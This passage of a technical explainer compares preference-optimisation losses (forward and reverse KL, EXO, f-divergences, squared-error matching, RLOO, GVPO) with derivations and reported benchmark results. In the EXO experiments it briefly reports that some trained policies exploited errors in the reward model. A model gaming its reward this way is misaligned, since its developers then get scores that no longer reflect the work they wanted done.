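These weights equal the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the implicit rewards at the start of training, when $p$ is still uniform. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes once $p$ matches $q$, whereas here a quadratic penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits the update by pulling every implicit reward back towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, $\hat r_i^*=\dfrac{G}{2\lambda}\,w_i$.

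This optimum is finite, but it isn't the reward-maximising policy with a KL penalty. For the four-score example with $\lambda=2$, the optimal implicit rewards are 0.394, −0.013, −0.163 and −0.218. The scores are evenly spaced, yet the gaps between these values are 0.41, 0.15 and 0.05. The second-best sample's implicit reward also stays slightly negative, whereas under the cross-entropy loss it would recover to 0.5. But the implicit rewards within a group cannot differ by more than $G/(2\lambda)$, so extreme scores can't move the model arbitrarily far from the reference.

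The experiments used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image pairs that often contains several pairs for the same prompt. Merging these pairs gave groups of two or more images, which the reward model PickScore scored. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 42.4 to 51.4, compared with 43.3 using the diffusion version of DPO. The larger SDXL improved from 55.1 to 59.2, compared with 57.2 using DPO. However, SDXL's accuracy at drawing the right number of objects fell from 42.8 to 39.7.

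*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* also measures the benefit of using score sizes separately from the benefit of knowing the winner, by changing only what the weights contain. The table gives Stable Diffusion 1.5's ratings from PickScore, which also supplied the training scores, and from ImageReward, an independent reward model.

| Information in the weights | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.243 | 0.165 |
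| Evenly spaced ranks | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Winner only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Scores, $\tau=0.01$ | 21.936 | 0.775 |
| Scores, $\tau=0.05$ | 21.992 | 0.811 |
| Scores, $\tau=1$ | 21.978 | 0.801 |

Using only the winner's identity gave 92% of the best improvement in PickScore and 95% of the best improvement in ImageReward. Using the sizes of the scores added the rest, at two temperatures that differ by a factor of 20. Lost information can't fully explain the poor result for ranks, because a ranking identifies the winner and also orders the other images. How strongly the weights favour the best image probably matters too, and evenly spaced ranks fix this regardless of the scores.

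## Choosing the direction of the KL divergence

The cross-entropy loss moves $p$ towards $q$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. Swapping the two distributions gives a different loss with the same minimum, and Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that developers should use that one instead. For one group, the two losses are

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_{i=1}^{G} q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_{i=1}^{G} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

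Forward and reverse KL differ in which distribution, the target or the policy, weights the log-probability differences. Forward KL is large when the policy assigns almost no probability to a completion that is likely under the target. Reverse KL is large when the policy assigns high probability to a completion that the target almost rules out, and it increases much less when the policy misses a good completion.

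### A policy that cannot match its target

Suppose a prompt asks for the length and weight of a blue whale in two sentences, and each sentence can use metric or imperial units. The reward model gives 3 to the all-metric answer, 2.5 to the all-imperial answer and 0 to the two mixed ones. The policy is too simple for its choice of units in the second sentence to depend on the first. Its only parameter is $t$, the probability of imperial units in each sentence. The group contains all four answers, the reference policy has $t=0.5$, and $\beta=\tau=1$, so $p$ equals the policy's probabilities.

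| | All metric | Mixed (both orders) | All imperial | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $q$ | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 2.65 |
| Best policy by forward KL ($t=0.385$) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| Best policy by reverse KL ($t=0.067$) | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 2.62 |

Forward KL keeps both kinds of good answer, but nearly half the policy's answers are bad, and its average score is barely above the reference policy's 1.38. Reverse KL nearly drops the all-imperial answer and almost reaches the target's average score. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that in the extreme case, where a model can represent only one of several separate components of its target, reverse KL selects the one with the largest weight and adds no direct penalty for missing the others.

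A real language model can condition its second sentence on its first, so it would pass this test. The example shows only which errors each loss tolerates when the model cannot match the target distribution exactly.

The losses also behave differently before training reaches a minimum. The derivative of reverse KL with respect to an implicit reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial \hat r_k}=p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right].$$

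For the prompt whose completions scored 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first pushes under reverse KL at $\tau=1$ are +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. Each is the score minus the group's mean, divided by four. Reverse KL therefore raises the second-best completion from the start, whereas forward KL lowers it slightly.

In reverse KL, the factor $p_k$ weakens the push on any completion to which the policy already gives a low probability. If $p_1$ had fallen to 0.001, with the rest shared equally, forward KL would push $y_1$ up by 0.643 and reverse KL by only 0.008. Reverse KL also lacks forward KL's bound of 1 on the coefficients. With the mistaken score of 20 for $y_4$, the first push on it would be +3.6 under reverse KL, compared with +0.75 under forward KL, and a score of 200 would raise the reverse KL push to +37. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that a loss concentrating on the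 top answers depends more on an accurate reward model.

### The names differ between papers

In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write every divergence with the policy first, so they call DPO's loss "reverse" and Ji and colleagues' loss "forward", the opposite of the usage here. Sun and colleagues call $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ "backward". Because the names vary, it is safest to check which distribution multiplies the logarithm.

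The term "reverse KL" can also cause confusion because many papers on reinforcement learning use it for the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the standard objective. The direction of that penalty is a separate choice from the direction of the loss between $p$ and $q$. Changing the penalty's direction changes the optimal policy, while changing the loss's direction only changes how training approaches it.

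### The argument for reverse KL

Ji and colleagues call their method efficient exact optimization (EXO). The argument is simplest when $\beta=1$, which makes $\tau$ the strength of the KL penalty.

**1. The usual objective is a reverse KL.** The derivation of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ rewrote reward minus penalty as a KL divergence. Keeping the constant gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

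Maximising the left-hand side is therefore the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. This holds even if the policy cannot equal $\pi^*$, in which case the objective is highest for the available policy with the smallest reverse KL.

**2. Samples from the reference policy can estimate it.** Reweighting by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns an average over the policy's completions into an average over the reference policy's:

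$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This still contains $Z(x)$, through $\pi^*$.

**3. The group supplies the missing constant.** Draw $G$ completions from the reference policy. The ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ average 1, so their sum is close to $G$ when $G$ is large. The sum of $e^{s_i/\tau}$ is close to $G\,Z(x)$. The two softmax distributions are then approximately

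$$p_i\approx\frac{1}{G}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad q_i\approx\frac{1}{G}\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z(x)}=\frac{1}{G}\,\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Substituting these into $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ gives the average in step 2. As $G$ grows without limit, the gradient of EXO's loss becomes $-1/\tau$ times the gradient of the reinforcement-learning objective.

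**4. The cross-entropy loss estimates the forward KL divergence.** The same substitution turns $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. DPO is a special case of the cross-entropy loss, so it also estimates the forward divergence.

For other values of $\beta$, EXO optimizes the objective for a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$, instead of for $\pi_\theta$ itself. The optimal policy is the same as in reinforcement learning with penalty strength $\beta\tau$. But if $\pi_\theta$ can't match that optimum, EXO may converge to a different policy than reinforcement learning would.

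The argument for preferring reverse KL depends on the policy's limited capacity. If the policy could represent $\pi^*$, both losses would lead to it. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models that generate one token at a time can't represent every distribution of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{s/\tau}/Z$. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is for a real model and reward model. In practice, training usually stops well before the policy matches $\pi^*$, so the difference in how strongly the losses push the policy during training may matter as much as the difference in their end points.

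The argument also depends on having many completions per prompt, especially once the policy has moved away from the reference. Suppose the policy now mostly writes a kind of answer that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples. A group of eight reference samples has a 0.8% chance of containing one, so nearly every group contains only answers that the policy now rarely writes. Forward KL has the same problem when $\pi^*$ favours answers that are rare under the reference policy.

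### EXO's experiments

In the first of the 2024 experiments, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ji and colleagues plotted that reward against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because a good method should gain reward without moving the policy far. At equal divergence, EXO achieved higher reward than DPO, whether learning from pairs or from scored groups. With scored groups, EXO's curve stabilized as the group grew. DPO's curve improved with four completions but became worse with eight, which Ji and colleagues attribute to forward KL's tendency to spread probability widely.

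They also compared the trained policies with the optimal policy on a randomly chosen test prompt, using 256 sampled completions. EXO's policy was close to the optimal policy where the reference policy's probability was high, while DPO's policy gave too much weight to unlikely completions, as the theory predicts.

The next tests used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and continue helpful dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the result to an answer from the starting model and to the preferred answer in the dataset:

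| Method | Summaries: starting model | Summaries: dataset | Dialogue: starting model | Dialogue: dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, pairs | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| PPO | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| Forward KL, scored groups | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| EXO, scored groups | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison of the two KL directions, because both methods fit the same softmax target. EXO leads by 8 to 23 points.

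The comparison on pairs changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the labels. A label that gives the loser zero probability would make reverse KL infinite, so EXO gives the winner $1-\varepsilon$ and the loser $\varepsilon$. This makes the target gap finite, as in cDPO, and equal to 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Part of EXO's lead on pairs could therefore come from the softer labels. DPO also did much worse than PPO on summaries here, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good. The DPO baseline may have been weak, although Ji and colleagues tested other settings.

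In the final experiment, Ji and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 to follow instructions, using 83,000 human-labelled pairs and 49,000 further prompts. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10% according to GPT-4 and 5% according to human annotators. They still saw some policies exploit errors in the reward model.

Later results don't all favour the reverse direction. *Listwise Policy Optimization* compared both directions on freshly sampled answers to reasoning problems and found the forward direction especially competitive.

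### Other divergences

Both directions belong to a larger family, the *f-divergences*. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$D_f(p\|q)=\sum_{i=1}^{G} q_i\,f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right).$$

If $f$ is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when $p=q$, so the proof that a match on every group gives the optimal policy still applies. Han and colleagues used this family to compare losses. With $u=p_i/q_i$, the first pushes for the four-score prompt are:

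| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | +0.394 | −0.013 | −0.163 | −0.218 |
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Alpha, $\alpha=0.1$ | $(0.9u+0.1-u^{0.9})/0.09$ | +0.368 | +0.106 | −0.130 | −0.344 |
| Jeffreys | $(u-1)\log u$ | +0.769 | +0.112 | −0.288 | −0.593 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12 u\log u-\tfrac12(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}$ | +0.086 | +0.010 | −0.036 | −0.059 |

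Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two KL directions. The alpha-divergence moves from reverse KL at $\alpha=0$ to forward KL at $\alpha=1$. On the dialogue task, Han and colleagues got their best results at $\alpha=0.1$, close to the reverse KL that EXO uses, and the win rate changed smoothly with $\alpha$.

When trained on pairs, models using the alpha loss beat the dataset's preferred summaries 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for EXO. In dialogue, the figures were 56.0% and 51.0%. With a reward model, the summary results are less clear because two papers give different win rates for EXO against the starting model. Han and colleagues quote 84.5%, below their own 87.5%, but the EXO paper gives 88.5%. Using the EXO paper's figure, EXO leads in both summary comparisons, while the alpha loss still leads in dialogue.

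Han and colleagues then tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, replacing the implicit reward with SimPO's, which has no reference policy, so SimPO is the right baseline. The alpha loss scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in four settings, but they report the best of several values of $\alpha$, and the differences are about the size of the benchmark's standard error. These tests give little reason to tune $\alpha$.

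*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) objects on theoretical grounds that the simplified loss for pairs doesn't in general preserve the optimal policy. That loss replaces the scores with a fixed label, which doesn't specify the correct gap between the two completions. The objection doesn't apply to groups with softmax targets.

Some papers use f-divergences to separate two distributions rather than to fit $p$ to $q$, so the choice of $f$ has a different effect. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) describes losses that estimate the divergence between the distributions of good and bad answers, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) builds an objective for ranked answers on the same kind of estimate.

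### Does reverse KL make answers less diverse?

Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in $k$ attempts. This second probability, called *pass@k*, falls when the attempts become too similar. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to reverse KL in *Beyond Mode Collapse*. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that fits the model to a softmax target within each group, in practice by using squared error. On ten kinds of optimisation problem shown as images, DMPO raised the average solution quality from 38.4% to 43.1% of a strong solver's.

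The theoretical argument for DMPO doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction. It treats GRPO as the limit in which the target's temperature goes to zero and the target puts all its probability on the single best answer. Minimizing forward KL to that target would also collapse the policy onto that answer. The experiment is also indirect, because it infers diversity from solution quality. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, so its outputs were less random. Replacing squared error with Jensen-Shannon divergence gave only 38.6%, so using a divergence that covers more of the target wasn't enough.

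GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target itself. With penalty strength $\beta$, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.001$, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000. When two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them at every $\beta$. If the reference policy favoured one of them by 100 to 1, the optimal policy does too. A perfect optimiser would therefore produce the lack of diversity that people blame on the algorithm.

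*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same concentration for whole strategies. If the best strategy has 10% of the reference policy's probability and its reward is at least 0.5 higher than every other strategy's, it gets at least 94% of the optimal policy's probability at $\beta=0.1$. A forward KL loss with the same target would have the same optimum, so this concentration is not specific to reverse KL, although the paper presents it as a failure of reverse KL.

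A flexible policy trained with reverse KL can also keep several kinds of answer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward whose optimal policy is a mixture of two separate bell curves, and the reverse-KL solution matches it exactly. Reverse KL drops a component when the policy can't represent both, as in the blue-whale example, or when the target no longer includes it.

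Experiments with the reverse KL penalty towards the reference policy support the same conclusion. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With the strongest penalty, 0.3, the model's diversity score on a meal-planning task was 0.93, about the same as the starting model's 0.91. The model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that replayed earlier correct solutions reached 81.6%.

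The direction of the penalty may matter more than the direction of the loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries in SQL, then tested it on two SQL benchmarks and on mathematics:

| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
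| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On Bird, which resembles the training data, the two directions performed equally well. On mathematics, only the forward penalty prevented the loss of ability. But the forward penalty applied only to prompts that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and it was computed from stored correct answers. The model was in effect still training on its own good answers, which could explain much of the benefit.

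A forward penalty also changes the target. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ gives $\pi(y\mid x)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/(\lambda-r(x,y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, then with $\beta=0.1$ the worse answer keeps 4.8% of the probability, compared with 0.005% under the reverse penalty. This preserves both old abilities and bad answers, and two answers with equal rewards still have the same probability ratio as under the reference policy.

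GX-Chen and colleagues correct that imbalance with MARA, a method that changes the rewards. MARA picks a good answer with high probability under the reference policy as an anchor, then raises the rewards of other good answers until the optimal policy gives them the same probability as the anchor. In the 100-to-1 case with $\beta=0.1$, the rarer answer needs an extra $0.1\times\log 100=0.46$ points. They report that, with either direction of the penalty, MARA makes answers more diverse without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. For a softmax target, the penalty strength is $\beta\tau$, so a developer whose policy has become repetitive should try a larger $\beta\tau$ or corrected rewards before switching the direction of the loss.

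## Matching reward differences by squared error

The losses so far turn scores and implicit rewards into probabilities before comparing them. A loss can also compare the rewards directly. With $\tau=1$, the optimal policy gives each completion an implicit reward equal to its score minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, so if $Z$ were known, ordinary least squares could fit the implicit rewards to the scores after subtracting this term.

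According to *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), an earlier method called UNA leaves $Z$ out. Without $Z$, adding 10 to every score for a prompt raises the target for every implicit reward by 10 in the loss $\sum_i(\hat r_i-s_i)^2$, even though the optimal policy stays the same. At $\beta=0.1$, meeting the new targets means making each completion $e^{100}$ times as probable.

The remedy is to subtract the group's mean from both sides. Write $d_i=\hat r_i-s_i$ for the mismatch on completion $i$ and $\bar d$ for its group mean. The loss is

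$$\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[(\hat r_i-\bar{\hat r})-(s_i-\bar s)\Big]^2=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{G}(d_i-\bar d)^2.$$

Adding $\beta\log Z(x)$ to every implicit reward raises their mean by the same amount, so $Z$ cancels. The loss also depends only on gaps between completions, because

$$\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}\Big[(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(s_i-s_j)\Big]^2.$$

Since the deviations $d_i-\bar d$ add up to zero, the derivative is simply

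$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial\hat r_k}=d_k-\bar d,\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}=\beta\sum_{k=1}^G(d_k-\bar d)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the centred scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5:

| Stage | Implicit rewards | Pushes $\bar d-d_k$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 2.50 |
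| During training | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4 | +1.0, +0.4, −0.3, −1.1 | 1.23 |
| Match | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

At the first step, the squared-error loss pushes each completion exactly four times as hard as reverse KL does at $\tau=1$, so the second-best completion rises from the start, as it does with reverse KL. The final implicit rewards are the same as with the softmax loss.

### A family of losses that differ in the distance

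Sun and colleagues treat squared error and the softmax loss as two members of one family, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). For a pair, every member has the form

$$\mathbb D\Big[\hat r_1-\hat r_2\;\Big\|\;\frac{s_1-s_2}{\tau}\Big],$$

where $\mathbb D$ is some measure of distance between the policy's gap and the target gap. Several published methods follow from a choice of distance and target:

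| Method | Distance | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL between win probabilities | infinite |
| cDPO | KL between win probabilities | the same finite gap for every pair |
| RPO as used for Nemotron-4-340B | KL between win probabilities | score gap divided by $\tau$ |
| IPO | squared | 0.5 for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | squared | score gap divided by $\tau$ |

IPO is thus the squared-error counterpart of cDPO. In the sky example, its target gap is 0.5 both between A and B, which happens to be right, and between A and D, whose scores differ by 3.

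$\tau$ is redundant in the squared versions, unlike in the softmax loss. Dividing the scores by $\tau$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\tau$, apart from a constant factor on the whole loss, so Sun and colleagues fix $\tau=1$ there and tune only $\beta$.

### On fresh samples, the gradient is that of RLOO

REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, samples completions from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. For the standard objective, that reward includes the KL penalty: $R_i=s_i-\hat r_i$, which is $-d_i$. The gradient of the objective $J$ is

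$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Differentiating $\hat r$ itself adds nothing, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero over the policy's own completions. For the same reason, one can subtract from $R_i$ any number that doesn't depend on $y_i$ without changing the average, and a well-chosen number makes the estimate less noisy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other completions:

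$$g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

A completion's distance from the mean of the others is $G/(G-1)$ times its distance from the mean of the whole group. For $y_1$, these distances are 2 and 1.5. Substituting $R_i=-d_i$ gives

$$g_{\text{RLOO}}=-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^G(d_i-\bar d)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=-\frac{1}{\beta(G-1)}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}.$$

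A gradient descent step on the squared-error loss is therefore an RLOO gradient ascent step with a different step size. Sun and colleagues define their squared loss with leave-one-out means, which only multiplies $\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}$ by $(G/(G-1))^2$, or 1.78 for four completions.

The equality holds only if we sample the completions from the current weights and treat them as fixed when taking the derivative. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, also tried differentiating through the sampling, since the policy's weights determine which completions appear. This adds $\tfrac12(R_i-\bar R)^2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ to the loss gradient. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on competition mathematics with four completions per prompt. RLOO and the plain squared-error gradient both gained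 about 4 points on the test set, as expected if they are the same method, while the version with the extra term gained 7.

That last result is hard to explain. At the $\beta$ of 0.001 in this experiment, the extra term initially far outweighs the ordinary one, and it lowers the probability of any completion far from the group's average, good or bad. When the model solves a problem less than half the time, the correct answers are farther from the average than the incorrect ones. The curves average only two seeds.

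### GVPO: the loss as a group variance

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, derived the same loss by starting from the gradient. They noted that the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO are all weighted sums of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, and that $Z$ drops out whenever the weights within a group add up to zero. They then used the differences between centred scores and centred implicit rewards as the weights. The method is called group variance policy optimisation because $\mathcal L_{\text{sq}}$ is $G/2$ times the variance of $d_i$ within the group.

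This form gives a short proof that the optimum is unique. Let $\pi_s$ be the sampler. With unlimited samples, the loss for a prompt is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_s}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)-s(x,y)\big].$$

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, because $\hat r-s$ then equals $-\beta\log Z(x)$ for every completion. Conversely, if the variance is zero, $\hat r-s$ is constant over all completions the sampler can produce, so $\pi_\theta$ is a constant multiple of $\pi^*$ on those completions. If the sampler can produce every completion that the reference policy can, both policies' probabilities sum to 1 over those completions, so the constant is 1 and $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

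The sampler may therefore be an older policy, another model or a mixture, as long as it gives some probability to everything the reference policy could write. Zhang and colleagues say that language models meet this condition automatically, because a softmax never gives any token zero probability. That is true at any sampling temperature above zero, but not with top-p sampling. Even without top-p, most possible completions never appear in training, which is the same practical limit that the softmax loss has.

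Uniqueness also doesn't guarantee that training finds the optimum. The 2025 paper says that uniqueness rules out suboptimal local minima, a claim missing from the 2026 version. The claim does hold in one case, where the only trainable weights multiply fixed features to give each completion's unnormalised log-probability. The centred implicit rewards are then linear in those weights, so the loss is convex and has no suboptimal local minima. This linearity doesn't hold when training a full language model. The softmax loss has the same unique optimum, so the theorem distinguishes GVPO from DPO but not from the distribution-matching losses.

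### Reward, covariance and variance

Expanding the variance gives a third view of the loss. With $\ell=\log\pi_\theta$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(d)=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,\ell)-\beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,\ell_{\text{ref}})+\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\ell)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term raises the log-probability of completions that score above average. The second keeps the policy's log-probabilities in line with the reference policy's, and the third limits the spread of the policy's log-probabilities.

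When Zhang and colleagues removed either the variance term or the covariance term, the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on all five mathematics benchmarks. When they removed both, the model learned at first but diverged after about 10% of training. It scored 73.0 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 83.8 with the full loss.

The algebra suggests that the two regularising terms belong together, as parts of $\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})$, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that each term plays its own stabilising role. Without the variance term, the loss is linear in $\ell$, and the policy can lower it without limit by widening the gaps the reference policy already has. Without the covariance term, the loss pushes the policy to make equally scored answers equally probable, the same fault that ruined InfoNCA without a reference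 policy. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the variance term lets a policy give some answers zero probability without penalty, but this holds only for answers that the sampler has stopped producing, because a sampled completion with a probability near zero makes the variance very large.

### Experiments with GVPO

The main experiments trained models on competition mathematics, with five completions per prompt and $\beta=0.1$. At each step the previous policy supplied both the completions and the reference probabilities. The table averages accuracy over five benchmarks:

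| Model | Before | GRPO | GVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.8 | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ten seeds | not given | 41.7 | 42.9 |

The ten-seed comparison is the most reliable, and its gain of 1.2 points is much smaller than the 5.3 points in the first row. GVPO was ahead on all five benchmarks in that comparison, but its lead was large compared with the variation between seeds only on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems. Performance changed little with $\beta$.

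A summarisation test is closer to aligning a model with human preferences. Zhang and colleagues sampled summaries of Reddit posts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model and trained with either DPO or GVPO. The average reward rose from 2.84 to 4.83 with DPO and to 5.75 with GVPO. Three crowd workers compared the two methods' summaries on 100 prompts and preferred GVPO's 66% of the time. GVPO used the sizes of the scores and DPO did not, so the comparison supports using scores but gives little evidence on whether squared error works better than a softmax target.

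### What GVPO++ adds

The extended version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), analyses resetting the reference policy to the latest policy at every step. If each step reaches its optimum, it multiplies every completion's probability by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales. After $n$ steps the factor is $e^{ns/\beta}$, which gives the optimal policy for a penalty of strength $\beta/n$ towards the original model. A hundred steps at $\beta=0.1$ are thus equivalent to a penalty of strength 0.001, weak enough for tiny score differences to dominate the final policy. Real steps stop short of their optimum, so the policy moves less than this, but $\beta$ no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

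The new version also adds baselines and tasks. Of the four added reinforcement-learning methods, GSPO came closest to GVPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 49.3 against GVPO's 52.0. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of 104 automatically checked puzzles and problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.9 in the mathematical domains with GVPO and 37.5 with GRPO. Gains in the other four domains ranged from 4 to 10 points.

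The largest addition is *distillation*, which trains a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher. With the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta=1$, the reference policy cancels and the loss becomes the variance of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{teacher}})$ within the group. The loss uses only the probabilities of whole answers, so the student and teacher can use different tokenizers.

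The students' answers tended to get shorter during ordinary distillation, so Zhang and colleagues divided each log-ratio by a power of the answer's length. Dividing by length stops $Z$ from cancelling in reward matching, but distillation has no $Z$ to cancel because the teacher is already a probability distribution. With a Llama teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8 for policy-gradient distillation. Results were generally worse with little or no length correction, so part of that lead comes from the correction rather than the squared error.

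### Centring only the true rewards

Resetting the reference has a theoretical justification too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE with a fixed reference policy first makes that answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. Squared error on fresh samples has the same gradient, so it shares this weakness if the reference stays fixed. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round without tying the final policy to the starting model.

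Their guarantees for squared error cover the loss behind the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2, which subtracts the mean from the scores but not from the implicit rewards:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r-(s-\bar s)\big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(\hat r-s)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)^2.$$

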